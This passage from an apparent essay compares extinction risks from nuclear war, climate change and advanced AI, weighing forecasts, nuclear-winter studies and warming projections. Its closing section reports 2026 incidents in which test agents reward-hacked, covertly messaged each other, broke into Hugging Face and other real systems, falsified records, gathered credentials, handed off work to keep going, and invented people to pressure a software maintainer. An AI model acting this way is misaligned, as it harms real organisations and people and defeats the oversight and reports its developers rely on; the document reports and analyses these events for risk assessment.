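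Earlier estimates of the nuclear risk vary widely. Among those the Forecasting Research Institute collected, the lowest was 0.005% by 2115, from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. That estimate was for an "infinite impact", meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The highest, from 2021, was 1.58% by 2100, more than 300 times as much, though it covered a somewhat different outcome.

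The tournament's AI forecasts can be checked against actual progress, and some were too cautious. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. Rough estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $60 million. Forecasters outside the tournament were also too cautious. Kestin and Soares point out that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted in 2021.

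These misses are a reason to give the superforecasters' low AI figures less weight, but a weaker reason to accept the experts' high ones. Unlike a forecast of slow progress, which can be proved wrong within two years, a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be proved wrong until then. Someone could also be right that AI would improve quickly and wrong that it would kill anyone.

Even a modest correction would change the ranking. If the superforecasters' chance of an AI catastrophe doubled from 2.13%, AI would pass nuclear war as a cause of mass death as well as of extinction. AI's five-to-one lead on extinction looks safer, but it also depends on whose nuclear estimate is right. The nuclear experts put extinction by nuclear war at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure and above the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. The two groups' estimates of a nuclear catastrophe differed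 only by a factor of two, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause.

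## Whether nuclear war could kill everyone

Nuclear explosions alone would leave most of humanity alive. Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and nine colleagues modelled six nuclear wars for the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. In the largest, 4,400 warheads hit cities in seven countries and kill 360 million people, less than half the threshold for a global catastrophe. But the team estimated that more than 5 billion others could starve in the nuclear winter that followed, most of them in countries that no bomb had hit. The risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on nuclear winter, which the tournament's superforecasters and nuclear experts seem to have disagreed about most.

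### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite buildings kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires among the rubble. If there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, with a column of hot air that carries soot high into the atmosphere. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but above about 12 kilometres there is little weather to remove it. There the dark particles absorb sunlight, warm the air around them and rise with it further into the stratosphere, where they can stay for years and spread around the world.

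The ground below gets darker, colder and drier. In one simulation of a full nuclear winter, sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% within the first couple of years and rainfall by about 58%, according to the earth science magazine Eos. Crops ripen late or not at all, especially in the far north.

Scientists have observed smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reach the stratosphere, rise further as the sun heated it, and last for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot each, while the smallest war modelled in the *Nature Food* study sends up 5 million. The fires support the claim that soot rises when the sun heats it, but they can't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

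Xia's team fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. They then worked out how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten their stored food.

| | Smallest war | Largest war |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 of 15 kilotons (India and Pakistan) | 4,400 of 100 kilotons (mainly the United States, its allies and Russia) |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
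| Greatest average cooling over farmland | 1.5°C | 14.8°C |
| Fall in calories from the main crops | 7% over the first five years | about 90% in years three and four |
| Direct deaths | 27 million | 360 million |
| People without food after two years | 255 million | 5.3 billion |

A war between India and Pakistan with 250 small weapons would leave 926 million people without food, which is enough for a global catastrophe.

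These death tolls depend heavily on the assumption that countries stop trading food. The team calculated that ending trade would leave about 5% of the world's people without enough food even if every harvest were normal. That is roughly 350 million people, more than in the smallest war. For that war, the team assumed people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock. Other researchers, who assume trade continues and people adapt quickly, think the world could avoid many or even all of the famine deaths. Avoiding them would be much harder in the largest war, because there would be too little food. Even if people ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing, an equal share would give each person about 1,080 kilocalories a day, slightly less than the body uses at rest.

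The study also leaves out factors that would worsen the famine, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and extra ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer. It leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, which would help. Nobody knows which omissions matter more, so the figure of 5 billion is best read as what could happen if the soot rose and governments coped badly.

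### How much soot would rise

Xia and her colleagues assumed that the soot had already risen high into the atmosphere. Scientists mainly disagree about whether it would, and most of the debate has been about a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs. Alan Robock and Owen Toon, who both worked on the *Nature Food* study, have argued since 2007 that fires from such a war could cool the whole planet.

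Researchers at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018). The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million in earlier studies. But nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the researchers skipped the fires and placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same cooling as Robock and Toon. Both groups used the same climate model, according to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), so their disagreement is about the fires.

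Robock and Toon objected that the simulation was too short and that its fire had too little fuel and too much wind. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which could push smoke higher. The Los Alamos researchers answered in their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. They tried a range of fuel loads, said the wind was light enough for a firestorm, and argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early. They conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but they thought a firestorm was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

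That may be right about South Asia, but a simulation without a firestorm can't show how high a firestorm would lift soot. We can also infer little from a war with 100 small bombs about one with thousands of larger bombs on American, European and Russian cities, the war that matters most for extinction.

Later studies have narrowed the disagreement only a little. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, found that the soot would affect sunlight for about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier simulations. The preprint *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) used a separately developed Canadian climate model to simulate the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed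 below about 15 kilometres and disappeared within a year, but the rest cooled the planet for much longer. With 24 million tonnes, the world was still about 0.6°C cooler on average in years six to fifteen.

In simulations by Cheung and colleagues, doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes more than doubled the amount that rose above 15 kilometres, from 2.0 to 5.2 million tonnes. If that pattern continued, large wars would be worse than a simple extrapolation from small ones suggests. But the model became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so they could not use it to check the 150-million-tonne case.

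University scientists have mostly found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the split to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of nuclear winter and the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore stressed the uncertainties. Ross, a historian who is openly critical of the laboratories, thinks they benefit from a strategy that allows for striking first, which makes less sense if the smoke would starve the attacker too. But many of the scientists who warn of nuclear winter also want disarmament, so suspicion of motives doesn't favour either side. The concession about the missing firestorm is a better reason to doubt the Los Alamos result.

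Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), includes no modelling of its own and does not say which side is right. It lists fires, their emissions and how societies would respond among the most uncertain steps, and calls for different research groups to run their models on the same scenarios. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

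The committee also questioned the size of the wars in older studies. Some researchers had assumed that countries would fire every weapon they had, while the committee thought they would more likely fire about half. Its large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the *Nature Food* study. A United Nations panel is due to publish another assessment in 2027.

### Why some people would probably survive

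If Robock and Toon are right about the soot and the largest war happens, more than a billion people would still have enough to eat at the end of the second year, according to the *Nature Food* study. Australia does best because its people live largely on wheat, and the simulated wheat harvest holds up or improves. This result may be too optimistic because the crop model includes only spring wheat. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both countries would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

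Unequal sharing of food would be terrible for most people, but it makes extinction less likely. If everyone received 1,080 kilocalories a day, everyone would slowly starve, whereas a country that kept its own harvest could feed its people. Extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, would mean that fewer than one person in 1.6 million survived.

Survivors would also live in many separate places, and whatever killed one group might spare another. If 1,000 isolated groups each had an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Their fates would not be independent, because a long, dark winter would affect many groups at once. But the cold would kill everyone only if farming, fishing and stored food could not keep people alive anywhere, including on the southern islands.

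A nuclear war could also lead to extinction later. It could destroy power grids, fuel supplies and ports, and survivors might lose the industry that would help them through a pandemic or a volcanic winter. A small population could recover over several centuries, or a second disaster could kill it first. Nobody has shown that survivors would fail to rebuild, but delayed extinction seems more plausible than the war killing everyone within a few years. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that the greatest long-term effect of a nuclear war might be on the values of the civilisation that recovers. A cruel regime taking permanent control of the recovering world could be an existential catastrophe even with hundreds of millions of people still alive.

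### How likely a war is now

In January 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29% chance that someone would explode a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050. That is about 1.31% a year, close to the historical rate of one year with such attacks (1945) in 79 years. If the annual chance stayed constant, the chance over a century would be about 73%.

Most of those wars would be far smaller than the ones that could threaten the world's food supply. The forecasters gave a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations, and an 11% chance of more than 1,000, if at least one nuclear weapon kills someone before 2050. Multiplying that 11% by the 29% chance that a weapon does kill someone gives about a 3% chance of a war with more than 1,000 detonations before 2050.

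Those forecasts came before New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The two countries could not extend it a second time. The world had about 12,500 warheads in 2023, after a decline that began in 1986. Ross reports that essentially all the nuclear states are modernising or expanding their arsenals. According to Ord, arms control campaigners also have less money, because the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the field's funding, withdrew.

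Accidents add to the danger. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. In November 1979 someone at the American air defence command loaded a training exercise into a live computer, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm came four years later. An accidental explosion could destroy a city, but a false alarm is the greater concern for human survival because it could start an all-out war. People have caught such errors every time so far.

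### One in a million

Vasco Grilo, a researcher who has worked on food supply after disasters, combined these questions into one calculation. He multiplied the yearly chance of a nuclear attack, the chance that it leads to a worldwide shortage of food, and the chance that the shortage kills everyone:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00000000055

That is about 5.5 in ten billion a year. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 over a century is roughly one in 100,000 a year, about 18,000 times higher, but it also includes the risk of a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

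The second factor, 4.22%, depends on how much soot a war would produce, which is disputed. Grilo ran a million simulated wars, varying the number of weapons, the targets and the amount of soot, and counted those that put more than about 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. He used two estimates of the soot produced per kiloton, one based on the work of Toon and colleagues and one on the Los Alamos simulations. The first is 68 times the second. A few hundred average warheads on cities would pass the threshold with the higher estimate, but it would take about 22,000, more than exist, with the lower one.

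Even so, the first two factors could not explain the difference between Grilo and Ord.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of extinction | How many times higher Ord's figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo's three factors | 5.5 in 10 billion | 18,000 |
| A nuclear attack is certain every year | 4.2 in 100 million | 240 |
| An attack and a worldwide food shortage are both certain every year | 1 in a million | 10 |
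| Grilo's first two factors, with a 1.8% chance that the shortage kills everyone | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

More realistic changes narrow the gap even less. If the chance of an attack were 4% a year and half of all attacks led to a worldwide shortage, the risk would rise about 36-fold, but the last factor would still have to be 500 times Grilo's figure to match Ord's estimate. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about the chance that the famine would kill everyone, which Grilo puts at one in a million. Ord did not calculate his estimate this way, but his total implies a chance of about one in 55 if Grilo is right about the other factors.

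Grilo's figure of one in a million comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. This is a weak basis for an estimate on which the answer depends, because it gives an average yearly chance of extinction over mostly ordinary years, and he applies it once to what would be the worst famine in history. Even at that average rate, the chance of extinction over ten years of nuclear winter would be one in 100,000. Humans are more numerous, widespread and inventive than other mammals, which should lower their risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

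Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on an influential 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Even if every worldwide food shortage were that severe, Ord's total would still be at least 180 times too high by Oman's estimate. Oman takes nuclear winter seriously, but on this point he is much closer to Grilo than to Ord.

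But very small probabilities require great confidence in the models behind them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that scientists have badly misunderstood nuclear winter, and that a worldwide famine would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. That possibility alone makes the last factor 0.1%, a thousand times Grilo's figure. He replies that unknown dangers could also make the true risk lower, but an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, and it can rise by far more. With a last factor of 0.1%, the risk over a century would be about one in 18,000, still far below Ord's one in 1,000. As an estimate of extinction alone, Ord's figure looks too high unless someone shows how the famine could reach everyone.

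Grilo puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in 100,000 a year, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. Both men rate the risk from AI far higher than the risk from nuclear war, but comparing Grilo's estimate for AI with Ord's for nuclear war would make the two risks look equal.

Better maps of what would burn in a modern city, and experiments on large fires, could settle much of the dispute about soot, but they would mainly improve estimates of the second factor. To estimate the last factor, researchers would need to find out whether people in the least affected places could keep growing food after the largest war without imported fuel, fertiliser or spare parts. They could test crops under the predicted light and temperatures, and study how isolated communities have survived long famines. If several regions could feed themselves for ten years, an estimate near one in 55 would be very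 hard to defend. An estimate of one in a million would be very hard to defend if crops failed everywhere, including in New Zealand.

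## Whether climate change could kill everyone

Warming could kill everyone only if it left nowhere that people could live and grow food. It hits the tropics hardest and would make some cold land easier to farm, whereas nuclear winter would do its worst damage to farming in the far north. Much of the harm from warming is already happening or nearly certain, but extinction would take far more warming than scientists expect this century, or a chain of disasters that nobody has fully worked out.

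### How hot it could get

The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). In October 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme projected in its annual Emissions Gap Report that present policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with further warming afterwards, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If governments kept all their pledges and met all their net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

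UNEP's headline figures are cautious because it attaches a 66% probability to them, according to OKO.press' *ONZ* (2026). Its central estimates are lower. The 2025 edition also had a headline figure of 2.8°C, but its central estimate was 2.6°C, according to Skeptical Science (2025). Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that follows government policy, gives a central estimate of 2.7°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). When it published the same estimate two years earlier, it gave a 33% chance of 3.0°C or more (Climate Action Tracker, 2024), and Common Dreams reported a 10% chance of passing 3.6°C.

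Those numbers allow a rough calculation of the chance of higher temperatures. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2100 is about 3%. A curve with a longer tail on the hot side (a lognormal) gives 4% to 5%. For more than 6°C, the bell curve gives about one in a million, and the longer-tailed curve gives between one in 5,300 and one in 2,300. Warming of 4°C is therefore unlikely but quite possible. The chance of 6°C depends almost entirely on the shape of the hot tail, which nobody has measured. Both calculations assume that governments neither strengthen nor abandon their policies.

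Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Ord explains that the doubling alone would produce about 1.2°C. Feedbacks add the rest, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and because clouds change. For forty years scientists could say only that sensitivity was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that it was higher. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and put the chance of more than 5°C at 5%.

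Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming. If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, which was about 280 before industry, then

eventual warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

The table gives the concentration that would eventually produce 4°C or 6°C.

| Climate sensitivity | Concentration for 4°C | Concentration for 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C (low end of the likely range) | 850 | 1,480 |
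| 3°C (the IPCC's best estimate) | 710 | 1,120 |
| 4°C (high end of the likely range) | 560 | 790 |
| 5°C (5% chance of being higher) | 490 | 640 |

The carbon dioxide concentration is now about 425 parts per million and has lately risen by about 3 a year. At that rate it would reach nearly 650 by 2100. If it stayed that high for the centuries that the deep ocean takes to warm, total warming would reach about 3.6°C with a climate sensitivity of 3°C, or about 6°C with a sensitivity of 5°C. Warming of 6°C is therefore more likely in later centuries than in this one.

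Some scientists think the IPCC's range is too low. James Hansen, who warned the US Congress about warming in 1988, co-wrote *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), which argues that sensitivity is about 4.5°C. This is a minority view, but if it is right, about 520 parts per million of carbon dioxide would be enough for 4°C of warming.

### Runaway warming and lethal heat

Bostrom counted a runaway greenhouse effect as the only form of global warming that poses an existential risk. Warm oceans give off water vapour, which traps heat and warms the oceans further. Past a certain point, the planet can't radiate heat away as fast as it absorbs sunlight, and the oceans boil. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt et al., 2013) found that greenhouse gases could in theory trigger this, but that human emissions probably aren't enough.

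A moist greenhouse would be lethal even without boiling the oceans. Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016) simulated a planet with no land and found that, at about 1,520 parts per million of carbon dioxide, changes in its clouds raised the average sea surface temperature above 57°C. But a planet without continents is a poor model of the Earth, and the geological record is evidence against the result. About 50 million years ago, according to the IPCC, the concentration was between 1,150 and 2,500 parts per million, and the world was 10°C to 18°C warmer than before industrialization. The sun was slightly fainter then, but the oceans remained, and mammals, including early primates, survived.

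Heat could kill people directly at much lower temperatures. Sweating cools the body poorly in humid air, so researchers use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated that some regions would start to pass this limit at around 7°C of global warming, and that at 11°C or 12°C most of today's population would live in such places. Later laboratory tests on young adults put the limit nearer 31°C, which would be reached with less warming than they calculated.

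That would be a disaster for South Asia and the Persian Gulf, but it would leave large areas habitable. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord noted that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas and some highlands would never pass the 35°C limit. Something besides heat would have to kill the people in these cooler places for humanity to go extinct.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. The *Global Tipping Points Report* (2025), by 160 scientists, concluded that warm-water coral reefs had already passed theirs. UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), warns that each further fraction of a degree makes irreversible changes to ice sheets, ocean currents and frozen ground more likely. According to Climate Action Tracker, 1.5°C of warming, together with deforestation,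 could turn much of the Amazon into something like savannah.

The fear is that such changes would reinforce one another until people could no longer control the warming. The IPCC estimated that thawing permafrost would release about 66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of warming. At 3°C that is about 200 billion tonnes, as much as people now emit in five years, and it would add about 0.1°C. The IPCC's upper figure would add a little over 0.2°C, and methane would add more. Ben Poulter, who co-wrote a September 2026 study of these emissions, warned that wetlands and wildfires will contribute too, according to Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026). These feedbacks make every projection worse, but on the IPCC's figures thawing permafrost alone would not turn 3°C into 6°C this century.

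The Atlantic current that carries warm water north is harder to judge. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that it weakened but did not stop in 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) followed some models beyond 2100 and found that it eventually shut down in 70% of the high-emission runs and 37% of the intermediate ones. A 2021 OECD study estimated that a shutdown on top of 2.5°C of warming would eliminate roughly half the world's land suited to wheat and maize. That could well cause a global catastrophe, but the remaining land would still feed many people.

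Warming could be more extreme if the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans broke up. Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) found in a simulation that this happened above about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide and would add about 8°C of warming. They simulated a small patch of cloud rather than the whole planet, so the threshold is uncertain. At the recent rate of increase, carbon dioxide would take about 260 years to reach that level.

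### Food and war

Harvests may not fall before 2100. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (2025) gives central estimates for wheat production in the 2090s that are above the present level, although the worst cases get worse as emissions rise. The world will also have about 36% more people to feed in 2100 than in 2018.

Hultgren and colleagues (2025) studied six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions and estimated that each degree of warming reduces food production by the equivalent of 4.4% of the calories people need, even after farmers adapt. At that rate, warming from today's 1.4°C to 6°C would reduce production by about 20% of the calories people need. This extrapolation is unreliable because crops can fail abruptly above certain temperatures. But in the worst nuclear winter, production of the main crops would fall by about 90% within four years.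 For warming to cause a similar loss, it would have to be several times more destructive than this estimate, and it would also have to ruin the northern land that it makes newly farmable.

A 20% food shortage could still kill hundreds of millions of people if rich countries outbid poor ones for grain. Hungry countries might also go to war. In Mach et al. (2019), a panel of experts estimated a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase armed conflict within countries, and a 26% chance that 4°C would.

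A nuclear war might threaten the species, though civil wars would not. If warming raised the chance of nuclear war by a quarter, the risk of extinction through nuclear war would also rise by a quarter, so an estimate of one in 18,000 over the century would become about one in 14,000.

### The dispute over worst cases

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. They cited a count of temperature mentions in IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its likelihood deserved. They also cited a high-emission scenario in which two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. They were most concerned about how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might combine. They added that a warmer world might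 be too weak to recover from another catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that researchers had, if anything, given extreme scenarios too much attention. Thousands of studies used an emissions path called RCP8.5, which assumed enormous growth in coal use and now looks implausible. Readers who took it for a forecast would be misled.

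Both complaints can be fair. A study of crops at 5°C of warming is useful whatever emissions path the modeller chose, but it doesn't show how governments, grain markets and armies would behave in that world, which is what Kemp and his colleagues wanted researched. Their case for research is strong, but a lack of research doesn't make a danger large, and they did not trace a full route from warming to human extinction.

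Ord agrees with the critics about RCP8.5. In his 2024 review, he judged that the world was heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard emissions paths. This and the narrower range for climate sensitivity made extreme warming less likely than he had thought when he wrote *The Precipice*, so he considered the existential risk lower, although he gave no new figure. He notes that cutting emissions reduced the danger, while the research on sensitivity showed that it had always been smaller than previously thought.

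The first of these trends has since stalled. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) records that projected warming has fallen from the 3°C to 3.5°C expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. But Climate Action Tracker finds almost no collective progress in the past five years, and its projection of warming under present policies has risen from 2.6°C to 2.7°C.

Ord's earlier estimate of one in 1,000 now looks high for extinction alone. If only warming above 6°C could kill everyone, the risk this century would be at most about one in 2,300 on the longer-tailed curve, even if such warming were certain to do so. If 4°C could be enough, and has a 5% chance of happening, it would have to cause extinction one time in 50 for the risk to reach one in 1,000. None of the routes above comes close to supporting odds that high. Ord's figure is easier to defend as he meant it, as an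 estimate of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

### Certain harm and long warning

Climate change may still cause more certain suffering than nuclear war or AI. Climate Action Tracker attributes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe to the summer of 2026. A further five to ten centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 would double flooding on low-lying islands across much of the tropical Pacific and Indian Ocean, and UN researchers quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* write that "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

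Bressler (2021) estimated that heat would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1°C. By most counts, that is more than the number of people who died in the Second World War, but it averages about a million a year over eighty years. Even ten times as many deaths would be too spread out to count as a global catastrophe, but someone who wants to prevent suffering has little reason to care how quickly people die.

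However, the slow pace of warming matters for survival. Leaders might have minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, and famine would follow within a year or two. A hostile AI might give no warning at all if it hid its aims. At the current rate of about 0.1°C every five years, the world would take about 230 years to go from 1.4°C of warming to 6°C. People could use that time to move, breed hardier crops and replace governments that failed them.

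People can't undo climate damage as quickly as they cause it. In UNEP's most hopeful scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C or 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to Mail & Guardian, that drop of two or three tenths of a degree would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or eight years of global emissions.

Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere from aircraft would be a cheaper way to cool the planet, but it could make warming sudden. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as the carbon dioxide remained. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, decades of suppressed warming could arrive within years, while survivors were trying to grow food.

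## Whether advanced AI would act against people

The case for ranking AI above nuclear war and climate change depends heavily on the claim that a capable system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Until recently, almost all the support for that claim was theoretical. But in the summer of 2026, AI systems under test broke into real companies and tried to deceive real people, although nobody had asked them to. None of them tried to kill anyone, so the incidents are better evidence about whether AI systems will respect limits than about whether they would threaten humanity.

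### How a system learns the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever it did in its high-scoring attempts, so developers' intentions affect what it learns only as far as the score reflects them.

About ten years ago, researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned rewards. They wanted it to race, but it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses this as an example of reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend.

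Better scoring would have fixed the boat's behavior. It is harder to fix a score that looks right but can't distinguish honest work from cheating. Suppose honest attempts at some difficult tasks succeed 20% of the time, cheating always succeeds, and initially 1% of attempts involve cheating. If each round of training makes cheating as common among all attempts as it was among the rewarded ones, the odds of cheating rise fivefold per round. Over four rounds, the share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 1% to about 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%. If the tasks were impossible to do honestly, only cheating would earn a reward.

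If the scorers caught four out of five cheats, cheating in this example would earn no more reward than honest work, and it would stop becoming more common. But only unnoticed cheating would still be rewarded, so training might also make the system better at hiding it.

OpenAI found a real case of this kind after the July incident. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. OpenAI thinks the rewards may have made that model more likely to cheat in later tests.

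A system trained this way may treat a passing grade as the goal and any rule in the way as an obstacle, even if it doesn't dislike people. To threaten humanity, it would also need a goal that lasted beyond one task and enough to gain from taking control away from people.

### The July break-in

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it left out some of the safeguards its customers get. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of those may have been impossible.

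OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks were a large part of the cause, because OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

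By then, many of the agents had already found their flags by cheating. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had found the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. But OpenAI's scorer checked only the flags, so the attack did not help them.

In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for data, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in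 which an agent did so.

Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the records, and all of these falsifications were apparently small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

According to the theory, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. But some agents in the incident agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, to gather information for the others. Many of these agents were almost out of time or thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. Other behaviour fits the theory better. Agents collected passwords and access that might be useful later, and the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with more time left, so the project could continue without it.

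The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, analyse most of it. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are fairly reliable, but the account of motives is less so.

### Other incidents in 2026

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found similar behaviour in its own work. Its *Incident Report* says that AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access open and switching off filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

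In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the exercise. A mistake in the instructions had made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. The ten runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

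OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The models were looking for flags, the hidden pieces of text that such tests use as targets. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected.

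The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. A newer, unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

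After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training. In late August it was still delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. This is mixed evidence for the third step in Carlsmith's argument, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying. The company reported significant costs and delays, which suggests that safe systems are hard to build, but it also chose to accept them.

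### Warning or accident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the July attack was "a major warning shot" that might be the last. People who fear misaligned AI can argue that the systems did what the theory predicts, pursuing success past the limits people had set and gaining access and allies as they did so.

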